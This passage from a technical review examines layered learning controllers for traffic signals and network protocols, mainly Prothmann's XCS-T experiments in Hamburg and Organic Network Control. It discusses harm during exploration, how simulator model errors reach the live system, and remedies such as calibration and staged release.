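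The methods also need different information. Interlocks need a list of which streams conflict and the time vehicles take to clear the intersection. Forbidden rules need a list of harmful actions for each situation, while a shield needs a requirement and a model of everything that could happen. Simulated testing needs a realistic model of what usually happens and how often, but no list of dangers.

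Forbidden rules or a shield would add little to the Karlsruhe controller, because its hard limits are the same in all traffic and the coding already enforces them. They would help more where the same action is harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. For example, opening the water tank's valve is safe at 50 litres but risks an overflow at 94, so a fixed list of permitted valve positions cannot prevent one. A simulated test at 50 litres would not prevent one either if widening later extended the rule's condition to 94.

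## What the experiments show about performance during learning

Hard limits can keep a learning traffic signal from causing collisions, but only experiments can show how much delay it causes while it learns. An average over the whole test can hide periods of longer delay. Suppose 1,000 vehicles arrive each hour for 13 hours, and the old signal plan delays each one by 20 seconds. The learning signal delays each vehicle by 16 seconds in 12 of those hours and by 40 seconds in the other. Its average delay of 17.8 seconds is 11% lower than the old plan's, even though it delayed 1,000 drivers by an extra 20 seconds each.

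One way to measure the harm is to count only the intervals in which the learner does worse:

extra delay = sum of nₜ × max(0, Dₜ − Rₜ).

Here nₜ is the number of vehicles in interval t, Dₜ is their average delay under the learner, and Rₜ is the average delay they would have had under the old controller. In the example, the extra delay is 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours.

A useful test therefore gives separate results for the first day, when the learner knows least, and for the worst interval. It also needs a second learner that explores freely in the same traffic, to show how much harm the layered scheme prevents. Without this comparison, a good result might only mean that the task is easy.

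### Two intersections in Hamburg

Prothmann tested the complete controller on AIMSUN models of two intersections in Hamburg. K7, where Kollaustraße meets Nedderfeld, has three arms and seven signal groups for motor traffic. K3, the intersection from the earlier search and parameter tests, is busier and has four arms and ten such groups.

The simulated traffic came from a regular workday's count of the cars and trucks making each turn in each 15-minute period. Each test day ran from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. Prothmann simulated three days in a row and repeated this ten times with new random seeds. The live layer had no rules at the start of day 1 and kept what it had learned for days 2 and 3.

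For comparison, Prothmann ran the city's own signal plans, which change once during the test day, at noon. The real signal at K3 can extend some of its greens when detectors register vehicles. Prothmann did not have the software for this, so the simulation gave those signal groups their longest green in every cycle. This affected at most four groups, so Prothmann expected little influence on the result.

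The street model kept running in real time during each simulated search. During a six-minute search, drivers therefore had to use a borrowed plan, as they would on a real road. Pausing the street model during searches would have made learning look faster than it is.

### Results from the first day onwards

The controller reduced average delay every day, including the first. The table gives the reductions relative to the city's plans, with the average number of searches in brackets.

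| Intersection | How the search layer tested plans | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | Webster's formula | 13.7% (84.7) | 14.3% (37.6) | 14.9% (37.5) |
| K7 | Simulator | 15.4% (130.9) | 16.1% (34.7) | 16.6% (29.2) |
| K3 | Webster's formula | 20.9% (99.4) | 20.5% (59.8) | 21.2% (58.5) |
| K3 | Simulator | 20.8% (145.1) | 21.1% (49.8) | 23.2% (32.6) |

The difference in delay between day 1 and day 3 is a rough measure of the delay added by starting without any rules. At K7, the delay on day 1 was about 1.4% higher than on day 3 with either method, which is 0.3 seconds on an average delay of 20 seconds. At K3, it was 0.4% higher with the formula and 3.1% higher with the simulator. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the reduction in delay at K3 with the formula fell on day 2. Even the largest difference is small compared with the 20% by which the controller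 reduced delay.

But the controller started learning at an easy time of day. Traffic is light at 6 a.m., so a poor plan does little harm, and the city's morning plan, designed for the rush hour, wastes green time. At K7, the controller quickly did better than the city's plan in this early period. It was only slightly better during the morning peak and clearly better for the rest of the morning. When the city's plans changed at noon, the controller's advantage disappeared for a while and then returned. Prothmann did not test the harder case of a controller that starts with no rules at 8 a.m.

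All three days also had the same underlying traffic and differed only in their random arrivals, so the test included nothing like the World Cup match. Day 1 partly makes up for this, because every situation is new to a controller without rules. But traffic on an ordinary workday changes fairly smoothly, so the nearest stored plan is usually a reasonable one to borrow. A sudden road closure would be a harder test of borrowing.

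The number of searches fell sharply after day 1 because stored rules already covered much of the traffic. It did not fall to zero, partly because random arrivals kept producing new combinations of flows and partly because the number of stored rules was limited. With the formula, the live layer reached its limit of 200 rules early on day 2 at K7 and then deleted some rules that would have been useful again. With the simulator, Prothmann raised the limit to 300 rules at K7 and 400 at K3. On day 3 at K3, the controller then needed 32.6 searches instead of 58.5.

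On day 1, by contrast, the version with the simulator requested about 50% more searches than the version with the formula. While a simulated search runs, XCS-T can encounter another situation that no rule matches and request a second search that the result of the first would have made unnecessary. At K7, this led to a request every six minutes on average. The extra searches produced a finer set of rules, which Prothmann considers the most likely reason for the slightly better results at K7. Other possible reasons are that the simulator ranks plans more accurately than the formula and that AIMSUN was also used to simulate the real street.

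### A loss at the start of the rush hour

At K3, the controller did slightly worse than the city's plan at the beginning of the morning peak, with both the formula and the simulator. Traffic was rising steeply, so the measured flows, which are averages over the last ten cycles, were lower than the actual flows. XCS-T therefore chose plans suited to the earlier, lighter traffic.

Suppose the cycle lasts 70 seconds and the flow in a lane rises by 12 vehicles an hour every minute. Ten cycles last almost 12 minutes, so the average flow over them matches the flow about six minutes ago and is 70 vehicles an hour too low. When the true flow is 700 vehicles an hour, the controller measures 630. With 30 seconds of green, Webster's formula gives a delay of 25.2 seconds at the measured flow and 37.4 seconds at the true one.

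This loss occurs because the measurement lags behind the traffic, not because of exploration. Testing rules more carefully would not prevent it, since a plan can be excellent for 630 vehicles an hour, and its prediction correct, but still be wrong for 700. More experience would not help much either, because the lag recurs every morning. Prothmann suggests averaging over fewer cycles or using counts from earlier days. Sommer and Hähner later added forecasts, which address the same problem, but their published averages cover seven hours and do not show whether the loss at the start of the peak disappeared.

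The size of the loss is also uncertain. Prothmann describes it only as slight, and the plotted delays are averages over ten runs, with bars showing the middle half of the values. A very bad quarter of an hour in a single run could therefore go unnoticed. The Hamburg study gives good evidence about performance on the first day but only a rough indication of the worst interval.

### Organic Network Control

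The Hannover group applied the same layered scheme to communication protocols, the procedures by which devices exchange data. A protocol has settings, such as how long a device waits before resending a message, that engineers usually fix in advance. *Dynamic Control of Network Protocols*, by Tomforde, Cakar and Hähner, describes a system called Organic Network Control that adjusts these settings while the network is running.

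As in the traffic controller, the live layer borrows settings from the nearest rule while an evolutionary search runs in a simulator. The live layer starts with one rule, which contains the protocol's standard settings. It therefore begins with the settings the network would have used anyway, which limits the early harm. In a first test with the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, the system improved the amount of data downloaded or the download time by up to 20%, a best-case figure that doesn't show how the system performed at its worst.

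Tomforde, Hurling and Hähner, in *Dynamic Control of Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, give a fuller account of a test with moving devices. In a mobile ad hoc network, devices pass messages directly to their neighbours without a base station. The test used a protocol for broadcasts, or messages meant for every device. The system controlled six of the protocol's settings, including how long a device may wait before forwarding a message and how often it announces its presence to its neighbours.

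The right settings depend on where the neighbours are. Each device divides its surroundings into 93 areas, with finer divisions further out, and counts the devices in each. The situation also includes the device's direction of movement. The system finds the nearest rule by comparing these counts after allowing for rotation and reflection, giving less weight to differences in areas further away.

The test used 100 simulated devices moving around a square with one-kilometre sides. Each controlled device had its own live layer and search layer. One simulator, MASON, represented the real network, and the search layer used another, NS-2, so that conditions in the search would differ from those in the network. The baseline was the protocol's standard settings, which engineers had optimised by hand.

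The score was the number of messages that a device and its neighbours received, divided by the number they forwarded. A high score means messages spread widely with little repetition. The whole network's score, averaged over three runs of 10,000 simulated seconds, rose 7.9%, from 0.876 to 0.946. The score of one device, which Tomforde and colleagues picked to illustrate the typical difference, rose 8.7%, from 0.827 to 0.899.

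The number of received messages rose by more than the number of forwarded messages fell, so the ratio did not improve only because devices forwarded less. However, the ratio does not show how many broadcasts reached every device or how long they took. A single device cannot measure either of these, so they could not guide the learning, but the experimenters could have measured them in the simulation.

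More importantly, the live layers had already trained for ten complete runs before the measurements began, so the results leave out any harm caused by exploration during that time. If those runs were as long as the measured ones, the training took almost 28 hours of simulated time. The published gains therefore show how well the system works after training, whereas the Hamburg study measured from the first vehicle onward.

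The plot for the single device still shows one brief loss about 1,800 seconds into the run, when its live layer tried a rule that did slightly worse than the standard settings. Tomforde and colleagues explain that the learner must sometimes try rules other than the best match. XCS-T, by contrast, always runs the plan with the lowest predicted delay. Trying another tested rule is a milder form of exploration than trying random settings.

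The group also adapted the system to wireless sensor networks. The small devices in these networks have too little computing power to run a search, so more powerful devices, such as those that collect the sensor data, search for their settings instead. With a protocol for detecting events, the controlled network performed better than one with fixed settings. *Cooperative Self-optimisation of Network Protocol Parameters at Runtime* (Tomforde, Kantert and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to TCP, which most internet connections use to make sure that data arrive complete. The paper also tried to reduce the drawbacks of searching in a simulator, and tested the result in a simulated network.

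### A learner that explores freely

Neither the traffic study nor the network study included a learner that was free to explore. *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems* (Richter, 2009) tested one on a simpler task, from the predator-and-prey family that researchers often use to study groups of simple agents. Forty simulated chickens move around a cage. When one is wounded, the others crowd around it and peck it, often to death. A controller tries to keep the number of deaths low by scattering the chickens with noise.

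The controller receives only three numbers, which describe how strongly the flock is clustering. Two are for the chickens' positions and one is for the directions they are facing. The controller then chooses how long and how loud the noise should be. In the main experiments it had 15 choices, five of which were silent.

Richter compared ordinary XCS with a fixed rule that made the same noise whenever the clustering passed certain thresholds. Richter had found good thresholds by trying many combinations in advance. XCS started without rules and kept switching between exploring and exploiting throughout the run. The table gives the number of chickens killed, averaged over 20 runs, with time in simulation steps.

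| Steps so far | XCS | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 17.0 |
| 2,500 | 46.9 | 40.2 |
| 5,000 | 85.5 | 83.3 |
| 7,500 | 122.2 | 128.2 |
| 10,000 | 160.1 | 166.4 |
| 100,000 | 1,347.6 | 1,754.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,210.2 | 17,676.2 |

Exploration made XCS perform worse than the fixed rule at first. XCS killed 35% more chickens in the first 1,000 steps, and after 2,500 steps it had killed 6.7 more, the largest gap in any count. It then did better than the fixed rule and had made up the difference by step 7,500. Over a million steps, it killed 31% fewer chickens.

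XCS did better than the fixed rule in the table, which was the best one using only noises that XCS was also allowed to make. But only 91 chickens died in 10,000 steps under another fixed rule that used louder noise, far fewer than under XCS. A designer who could choose any noise would therefore have done better at first with a fixed rule than with learning.

Free exploration was practical here because there were few actions. A noise lasted seven steps on average, so XCS made about 360 decisions in the first 2,500 steps. At an intersection with one decision every 2.4 minutes, the same number would take 14 hours. When Richter allowed more than 39 different noises, XCS no longer improved within a million steps. A traffic signal has thousands of possible plans, and the number of decisions XCS made in a million steps would take roughly 200 days or more at the intersection.

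### Adding a simulator to the free learner

Richter then added a simple search layer to XCS. Ordinary XCS gives the same default prediction to every rule it creates for an unfamiliar situation. The new version first tried each of the 15 actions once in a copy of the chicken simulation and used each result as the prediction for the corresponding rule. The copy was exact, so the simulator had no model error.

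The improvement was marginal. The two versions differed by only one or two deaths per 1,000 steps, and the new version did not need fewer interventions. Richter offers three explanations:

- The three clustering numbers do not show how healthy the chickens are. A noise that saves a healthy flock may come too late for a wounded one, so one trial is a poor guide to all the situations that a rule covers.
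- A rule's starting prediction loses influence as live results come in.
- The prediction was 40 minus ten for each chicken killed, with a minimum of zero. It could take only five values, so many of the 15 actions received the same prediction and the choice among them was often random.

The second effect may have been very strong. If Richter's program used the early averaging common in XCS, each simulated trial affected the choice only until XCS first used the rule.

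This experiment is weak evidence about the traffic controller for another reason. Richter's version added all 15 rules to the live layer, including those that had done badly in the simulator, and XCS continued to try actions at random. The simulator gave the learner better starting estimates but did not stop it from carrying out bad actions. In the traffic controller, only the best of several hundred simulated plans reaches the street, and XCS-T never chooses at random. The result therefore suggests that better starting estimates alone may achieve little, even with a perfect simulator, but it does not show how much filtering out bad rules achieves.

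Dividing the task among several copies of XCS worked better than adding the simulator, though not in every arrangement. Richter tried three:

| Arrangement | Result compared with a single XCS |
|---|---|
| One copy chooses the length of the noise and another its loudness | Worse at first, about the same at the end |
| Each of three copies sees one clustering number and proposes a noise, and the controller uses the average | Better from the start, nearly the same at the end |
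| Each of three copies sees one clustering number and votes for or against noise, and a fourth chooses the noise from the votes | Faster learning and better results |

The first arrangement failed because length and loudness have to suit each other. The other two need fewer trials because each copy has less to learn. But all the trials still take place in the live system, and the designer has to know how to divide the task.

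### The comparisons that are missing

None of the traffic studies discussed here ran unrestricted XCS on the Hamburg intersections, and Larry Bull's experiments cannot replace that test because they used a simpler signal. Prothmann's argument that free exploration would cause great delay is convincing, but it is based on reasoning about random plans, not on a measured comparison.

The earlier example gives a rough estimate of the likely harm. Two lanes carry 500 and 480 vehicles an hour and share 40 seconds of green in a 50-second cycle. If each lane gets at least eight seconds, there are 25 ways to divide the green in whole seconds, and 12 of them overload one of the lanes. A learner that chose at random in half of its decisions would run an overloading plan about a quarter of the time. The resulting queues would also delay drivers during the good plans that followed. With more phases sharing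 the green, the proportion of bad plans would probably be higher.

The experiments also don't compare XCS-T with a controller that stores nothing and runs a new search every few minutes. This would be feasible with Webster's formula, because a computer can complete a search almost instantly. If such a controller did as well as XCS-T, the reduction in delay at K7 and K3 would be due to optimisation, and the stored rules and their live corrections would add little. The similar results for days 1 and 3 make this a real possibility. The case for storing rules is stronger with the simulator, where a search takes minutes and drivers have to wait for the result.

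The city's plans are also an undemanding baseline. They change once during the test day and do not respond to traffic, while the organic controller needs extra detectors to measure the flows. A signal that used the same detectors to extend its green phases would be a fairer comparison. Sommer and Tomforde mention later comparisons with signal plans from Hannover and with related control methods, but these address general performance more than the performance lost to exploration.

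### The record on real roads and networks

All of these results come from simulations, including those for Hamburg, where only the layouts, traffic counts and signal plans were real. No account published up to 2026 appears to describe a layered controller of this kind running a real intersection or communication network. The traffic system was still a research project in 2023, when Tomforde, Ohl and Thomsen worked on making its coordination of neighbouring signals respond to incidents (*Incident-Aware Distributed Signal Systems in Self-Organised Traffic Control Systems*).

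Other adaptive controllers have been tested on real streets. *Braunschweig test field*, a page by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes trials in 2016 at Tostmannplatz, a complex junction in the north of Braunschweig. Engineers installed magnetic sensors in the approach lanes and tested two control methods, one based on the time that vehicles lose and one on cooperation. Drivers lost less time than under the original control. Neither method uses the layered scheme, so the trials provide no evidence about its safety, but they show that such an experiment is possible at a city junction.

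A road trial of the layered controller could begin cautiously, because the ordinary signal can take over at any time. Engineers could first let the layered controller choose plans without running them. Whenever it chose the plan already in use, they could compare its predicted delays with the measured ones. Once it was running the lights, they could switch back to the old plan if delays passed a set limit. The trial would also expose the controller to faults that are easy to leave out of a simulation, such as a broken detector that shows an empty lane when cars are queuing there.

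## How errors in the simulator reach the live system

At a real intersection, the search layer's simulator would sometimes be systematically wrong. Real drivers might start more slowly than simulated ones, for example, or delivery vans might regularly block a lane. A model error like this distorts every run in the same way, so longer tests do not reduce it.

### Overrated and underrated plans

XCS-T always runs the matching plan with the lowest predicted delay, and it corrects only the rules that proposed that plan. The effect of a model error therefore depends on whether it makes the predicted delay too low or too high.

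If the simulated delay is too low, the plan looks better than it is. XCS-T then runs the plan and corrects the prediction. Three uses remove about half of the error, which takes seven minutes with a 70-second cycle. In the earlier example of an overrated plan, XCS-T switched to a better one after four uses. This live correction is the scheme's main defence against model error. It works well for small errors, because drivers lose little time while it takes effect.

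If the simulator overestimates a plan's delay, the plan looks worse than it is, and XCS-T runs another plan instead. Running the other plan gives XCS-T no data on the first, so XCS-T keeps the wrong prediction.

Suppose a plan causes a delay of a seconds, the simulator overestimates that delay by e seconds, and a rival plan has a correctly predicted delay of b seconds. XCS-T keeps running the rival as long as b is less than a + e. If the rival is the worse plan, each driver waits b − a seconds longer than necessary, which is less than e. The same limit applies when the simulator overrates a plan by underestimating its delay. A two-second model error therefore adds less than two seconds to each driver's delay when XCS-T chooses between two such plans. Drivers face this extra delay for minutes when a plan is overrated, but can face it for months when one is underrated.

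XCS-T may still try an underrated plan. In light traffic, random variation in the measurements makes the competing rule's prediction fluctuate by about half a second, so XCS-T will soon try a plan that trails by a few tenths of a second, but hardly ever one that trails by three seconds. It may also try an underrated plan if traffic moves into a range that only that plan's rule covers, or if it deletes the competing rule when its store is full.

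### When every prediction is wrong by the same amount

An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change how the search ranks them, but it can distort later comparisons with older rules. If the simulator adds five seconds to every delay, the search still finds the right plan, but XCS-T then compares the new rule's prediction with those of older rules, which live results have already corrected.

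Suppose the intersection is running a borrowed plan with an actual delay of 25 seconds, and live results have lowered its predicted delay to 26 seconds by the time the search ends. The new plan's actual delay is 22 seconds, but its rule starts with a prediction of 27. XCS-T keeps the borrowed plan because its predicted delay is lower, and drivers each lose three seconds whenever both rules match.

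If the simulator predicted five seconds too few for every plan, the new rule would start with a prediction of 17 seconds. XCS-T would run the plan at once, correct the prediction to about 22 seconds and rightly keep using the plan. Optimistic errors cause some bad trials, but they don't prevent good ones, as pessimistic errors can. Some reinforcement learning programs deliberately start with optimistic estimates for this reason. Selecting the luckiest simulated plan also adds a small bias, which is at least in the optimistic direction.

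### Plans that never become rules

The search layer tests several hundred plans and sends only the highest-scoring one to the live layer. If the simulator wrongly scores a good plan below another, that plan never reaches the live layer.

Suppose lanes A and B carry 500 and 480 vehicles an hour and share the green time equally, with 10 seconds per cycle for changeovers. In the simulator, one waiting vehicle leaves every 2 seconds. On the street, which has many trucks, one leaves every 2.4 seconds. Webster's formula gives these average delays:

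| Plan | In the simulator | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| 45-second cycle | 15.8 s | 26.1 s |
| 60-second cycle | 16.7 s | 23.1 s |

The search picks the 45-second cycle, which is the best even split in the simulator. On the street, the lanes are closer to full capacity, so a 60-second cycle, which spends less time on changeovers, would save each driver about three seconds. Live results soon raise the stored rule's prediction to about 26 seconds. But the 60-second cycle has no rule, so the system gets no live results that could show it is better. XCS-T requests a new search only when no rule matches, so it does not request one here, however long the measured delay.

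The same wrong figure can also make the capacity check accept a plan that overloads a lane. With 30 seconds of green in a 70-second cycle, a lane can handle 771 vehicles an hour if one leaves every 2 seconds, as assumed, but only 643 if one actually leaves every 2.4 seconds. If 700 arrive each hour, the check accepts the plan and the queue grows by 57 vehicles an hour. The measured flow doesn't reveal the overload, because the controller counts only the 643 vehicles that get through. Only the measured delay shows the problem, provided that the detectors can register the whole queue.

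In the outlook of the thesis, Prothmann acknowledges the central weakness. Live correction requires the controller to run wrongly rated plans, and it does not remove the cause of the error from the simulator. In the truck example, each search would again favour cycles that are too short, and live results would have to correct each rule separately. On the first morning, a typical plan would not run often enough to be corrected this way.

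### AIMSUN as both street and simulator

The Hamburg experiments could show little about how simulator errors reach the live system, because AIMSUN simulated both the street and the search layer's tests. Prothmann took two precautions to keep the two simulations from being too alike. The search layer received only the flows measured by the simulated detectors, not the true arrival rates programmed into the street model. The two simulations also used different random seeds, so the sequence of cars in a plan's test differed from the sequence on the simulated street.

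These precautions introduce measurement error and random variation, but no model error. If AIMSUN's drivers start faster than real ones, they do so both in the test and on the simulated street, so the plan that performs best in the test also suits that street.

The models were also uncalibrated, meaning Prothmann had not adjusted their settings to reproduce the traffic at the real intersections in detail. Prothmann accepts this in the thesis because researchers and engineers already use AIMSUN and similar simulators successfully, including to evaluate signals, and because the aim was to study how the controller adapts and learns, not to build the best controller for one particular intersection.

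The second reason is sound for much of what the experiments measured, because the controller had to cope with changing traffic, noisy measurements and slow searches whether or not the simulated intersection behaved like the real one. But the controller also has to correct the simulator's mistakes, and this test included almost no systematic ones.

The runs with Webster's formula are a partial exception. The search layer used the formula while AIMSUN simulated the street, so the two could disagree systematically. The reduction in delay was at most two percentage points smaller than with simulated tests. This suggests that the scheme tolerates a moderately inaccurate model, but the test was mild because the formula is fairly accurate for the kind of plan a search usually ends with.

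The Hannover group's test with mobile devices used two different simulators, but it does not show how much the mismatch between them hurt performance. Researchers could measure the effect by slowing down the vehicles on the simulated street, but not in the search layer, and recording the extra delay, although Prothmann did not try this.

### What signal controllers lose in another simulator

*Sim2Signal* reports such experiments for controllers trained by reinforcement learning in one simulator, CityFlow, and then run in another, SUMO, which stood in for real streets. The researchers first matched the two simulators on ten road networks in the United States, Germany and China. Afterwards, average travel times in the two differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds.

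They then changed how vehicles behave in SUMO. In the snow setting, vehicles accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6, brake more gently and start half a second late. The table gives average travel times at the five single intersections for DQN, a standard neural-network learner, and for a signal with fixed 30-second phases.

| Intersection | DQN, normal | DQN, snow | Fixed phases, normal | Fixed phases, snow |
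|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 151 s | 1,179 s | 198 s | 221 s |
| Bullhead City | 127 s | 2,187 s | 183 s | 223 s |
| Cologne | 55 s | 304 s | 114 s | 290 s |
| Ingolstadt | 36 s | 276 s | 54 s | 113 s |
| Hangzhou | 114 s | 309 s | 277 s | 477 s |

DQN did better than fixed phases at every intersection in normal conditions, but worse at four of the five in snow. At Bullhead City, traffic almost stopped, and only 71 vehicles completed their trips in an hour.

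Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the results depend heavily on the controller. In snow at Bullhead City, the average travel time was 150 seconds with PressLight, another learning controller, and 2,187 seconds with DQN. The experiment therefore shows that a model error can make a trained controller fail completely, but not how often this would happen.

Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, also moved controllers from CityFlow to SUMO. In a row of three intersections, the average travel time rose from 121 seconds to 310 in simulated rain and 473 in snow. In a grid of 16 intersections, it rose from 327 seconds to 486 and 593. They do not report matching the simulators first, so other differences between CityFlow and SUMO may explain part of the increase.

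XCS-T would probably fail less severely than DQN. DQN chooses a phase every ten seconds, so one bad choice can create an unfamiliar queue that leads to more bad choices. An XCS-T plan gives every signal group some green in each cycle, so it is more like the fixed phases in the table. Travel times under the fixed phases rose by 12% to 154% in snow, partly because slow vehicles take longer under any plan, but traffic kept moving.

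None of these experiments took place on a real road. Some studies also still use uncalibrated simulators. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46% less delay than with fixed timings, but uses default simulator settings and leaves calibration with field data to later work.

Detectors on real roads also supply bad data. *Sim2Signal* cites a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter reported nothing and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. With such data, even a perfect simulator will test plans against traffic that differs from what is on the road.

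### Calibrating the simulator with live results

Prothmann suggests adding automatic calibration to the controller to correct the model itself, and points to successful examples in robotics and traffic simulation. The controller already collects the necessary data. After the controller runs a plan, the search layer could simulate it with the same flows and compare the simulated delays with the measured ones.

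In the truck example, the controller would measure about 26 seconds where the simulator predicts 15.8. Raising the simulator's time between departures from 2 to 2.4 seconds would remove the difference, and the next search would choose a longer cycle. The search layer could also retest stored plans that have never run, correcting the ratings of underrated rules without a trial on the street.

A single measurement can have several explanations. If departures were still two seconds apart but each lane lost 2.7 seconds at the start of green, the 45-second plan would also have a delay of about 26 seconds. Results from plans with different green times would help distinguish the two causes.

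In the *Sim2Signal* experiments, one method estimated five vehicle settings, such as acceleration and following distance, from runs in SUMO. It then continued training the controller in CityFlow with the new settings. The table compares its results for DQN in snow with those of two other remedies:

| Intersection | No remedy | Calibration | Varied simulators | Grounding with an uncertainty check |
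|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 1,179 s | 214 s | 244 s | 238 s |
| Bullhead City | 2,187 s | 146 s | 152 s | 143 s |
| Cologne | 304 s | 246 s | 263 s | 207 s |
| Ingolstadt | 276 s | 161 s | 173 s | 161 s |
| Hangzhou | 309 s | 228 s | 264 s | 233 s |

With calibration, DQN did better than fixed phases everywhere except Ingolstadt. The figures for the remedies are somewhat overstated because each is an average of the five best evaluations. Calibration also used 100 one-hour runs in SUMO while the controller was still changing. On a real road, this would expose drivers to 100 hours of a controller that might still work badly. The layered controller could calibrate with less disruption by using data from its ordinary operation, as long as it had a tolerable plan to run.

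### Testing plans in varied simulators

If nobody knows how drivers will behave, the search layer can test each plan with several vehicle settings. In the truck example, the average delay across departures every 2 and every 2.4 seconds is 20.9 seconds for the 45-second cycle and 19.9 seconds for the 60-second cycle. Choosing the longer cycle adds 0.9 seconds of delay if the original simulator is right and reduces delay by 2.9 seconds if traffic on the street is slower. However, testing every plan twice doubles the simulation time.

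Training with varied vehicle settings worked almost as well as calibration in the snow experiment and needed no data from SUMO. This approach is less dependable for other errors. At Ingolstadt, DQN had an average travel time of 40 seconds with slightly noisy detectors, but 108 seconds after training with varied detector faults.

*Sim2Signal* concludes that the most effective remedies generally estimate what has changed. When signals at Tempe responded 20 seconds late, DQN's average travel time was 516 seconds. Training with the same lag reduced it only to 509 seconds, but a version that also predicted traffic conditions at the time the signal changed reduced it to 167 seconds.

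Varying the training traffic can also help. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* found that a controller trained on one traffic pattern did well on similar patterns but worse on very different ones. The layered controller needs this variety less because each search simulates the flows the detectors have just measured.

### Estimating how wrong a prediction may be

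Grounding changes the simulator's behaviour without identifying which settings are wrong. One neural network learns from the target system to predict the traffic after a given action. A second network finds the action that produces the same result in the simulator, and the simulator carries out that action instead. For the three intersections in a row, Turnau and colleagues used grounding to reduce travel time from 310 to 263 seconds in rain, but only from 473 to 456 seconds in snow.

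The networks' corrections can also be wrong, especially where the networks have little data. *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (2023) introduced a check that rejects a correction if its estimated uncertainty is too high. In *Sim2Signal*, grounding without the check recovered almost none of the loss from changed vehicle behaviour, while the version with the check did about as well as calibration. Turnau and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from adding a similar check to their own method. Travel time fell by two or three seconds, less than the typical variation between their three runs.

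A new rule's error estimate currently has no effect on whether XCS-T chooses that rule's plan. XCS-T could use uncertainty estimates to decide when to try a plan that looks worse. For example, if earlier comparisons showed that simulated delays are usually within five seconds of the real ones, XCS-T could try a new plan once when its predicted delay minus five seconds was below the lowest current prediction.

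In the pessimistic simulator example, the new plan's predicted delay is 27 seconds, but the real delay could be as low as 22, so XCS-T would try the plan and find that it was better. If 27 had been correct, each driver would have waited about two seconds longer during the few minutes of the trial. This rule would bring back some exploration, though only of plans that had already come out best in a simulated search. The traffic experiments did not test it.

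### Releasing plans in stages

The live layer could also introduce a new plan gradually, running it for two cycles and stopping if the measured delay was much longer than predicted. Delay in light traffic varies randomly by about 1.5 seconds, so a limit of six seconds above the prediction would rarely reject a good plan by chance. The overrated plan in the earlier example, which was ten seconds worse than predicted, would run once instead of four times. A gradual introduction limits the harm from overrated plans but does not find underrated or discarded ones.

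A plan can go through earlier stages before it reaches the street. *Sim2Signal* describes projects that built a calibrated model of one site or connected a commercial signal controller to a simulator. Connecting a controller can reveal faults in how the equipment carries out commands, but the traffic is still simulated. Because the developers tested each system as a whole at a single site, it is hard to tell which precaution helped, or by how much. The evidence for staged release is therefore weaker than the evidence for calibration.

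### Replacing the simulator with test traffic

Some systems are hard to simulate because the result of an action depends on what many other devices do. Organic Network Control's search layer needs a simulator that can model one device independently of the others. Tomforde and colleagues explain that this works when a setting's effects are mainly local, as in mobile ad hoc networks. The approach had worked less well for BitTorrent, in which many computers exchange parts of the same file. For TCP, they therefore looked for a way to do without the simulator.

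They considered letting ordinary XCS explore in the live network, but rejected it. Learning would take extremely long, and a bad setting could trap the system in a state in which it could no longer communicate. Instead, two computers test settings on each other when the network is quiet:

1. One computer picks a partner at random from those it knows and asks it to take part.
2. An evolutionary algorithm proposes values for ten TCP settings, such as the maximum segment size and the size of the receiving buffer.
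3. Both computers use these settings for a fixed time while the first sends artificial web traffic, which the partner receives and deletes.
4. The measured performance becomes the score for the settings, and the algorithm proposes new ones.

A bad setting affects only the test data, though the test uses some of the network's capacity. The system also starts a search when its performance is unsatisfactory, even if it already has a matching rule. XCS-T lacks this second trigger, which would have prompted a new search in the truck example.

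In one experiment, a computer began with deliberately bad settings and no rules. After five simulated days, it reached about 92% of the theoretical maximum score. Its final segment size was 586 bytes, close to the standard 536, and its buffer size was the standard 7,504 bytes. It had matched the settings that engineers had optimised by hand but not improved on them. In 27 further runs of 15 simulated days each, the results became more consistent as the system learned. Tomforde and colleagues expect larger benefits in disturbed networks, such as those that lose many packets, but they did not test this.

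On a real network, the method would avoid errors in modelling the connection, but the artificial web traffic might still differ from what users send. The experiment could not show how much accuracy the method gains, because the whole network, including the test connections, was simulated in OMNeT++. The method also requires a live system that can run harmless tests when it isn't busy. An intersection may be quiet at night, but there are no test cars to send through it.

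## Other systems that search in a model and choose in the world

In the early 1990s, before the organic computing group's work, robot researchers let a program search in a simulator while a live system ran on the best result so far. Google has done the same for its data centres. The designs differ in what the program searches for in the model, what it may send to the live system, what the live system still learns for itself, and what happens when the model does not match the world.

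### Anytime Learning

In *An Approach to Anytime Learning*, Grefenstette and Ramsey (1992) proposed a robot controller with two programs that run side by side. The execution system controls the robot by following a strategy, which is a complete set of condition–action rules. Meanwhile, the learning system uses a genetic algorithm to evolve better strategies in a simulator. In the test task, a simulated tracker had to stay within a certain distance of a target that moved and turned at random.

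*Case-Based Anytime Learning*, by Ramsey and Grefenstette, describes a later version that checks the simulator against the world. A monitor uses standard statistical tests to compare the averages and variances of the target's 50 most recent speeds and turns with the values in the simulator. If a test finds a difference, the monitor copies the observed values into the simulator, and the genetic algorithm restarts. At regular intervals, the learning system also uses the simulator to compare its best new strategy with the current one. If the new one does better, the execution system adopts the whole strategy.

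Anytime Learning therefore uses live data to update its simulator but not to learn how well its strategies work in the world, while XCS-T uses live data only to learn how well its rules work. In the truck example, where vehicles left every 2.4 seconds instead of the simulated 2, XCS-T corrected its estimate of the delay for the 45-second cycle but never looked for a better cycle. Anytime Learning could measure the time between departures, update the simulator and find the 60-second cycle.

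It could do so only if the designer had made that time an adjustable setting. In *Combining Experience with Quantitative Models*, Grefenstette and Ramsey leave it to the designer to identify the uncertain parts of the simulator and supply plausible ranges for them. If the designer had overlooked departures, the monitor would find nothing wrong, however long the queues became. Grefenstette and Ramsey suggest that the monitor might also compare a strategy's actual performance with what was expected, which would at least reveal the problem.

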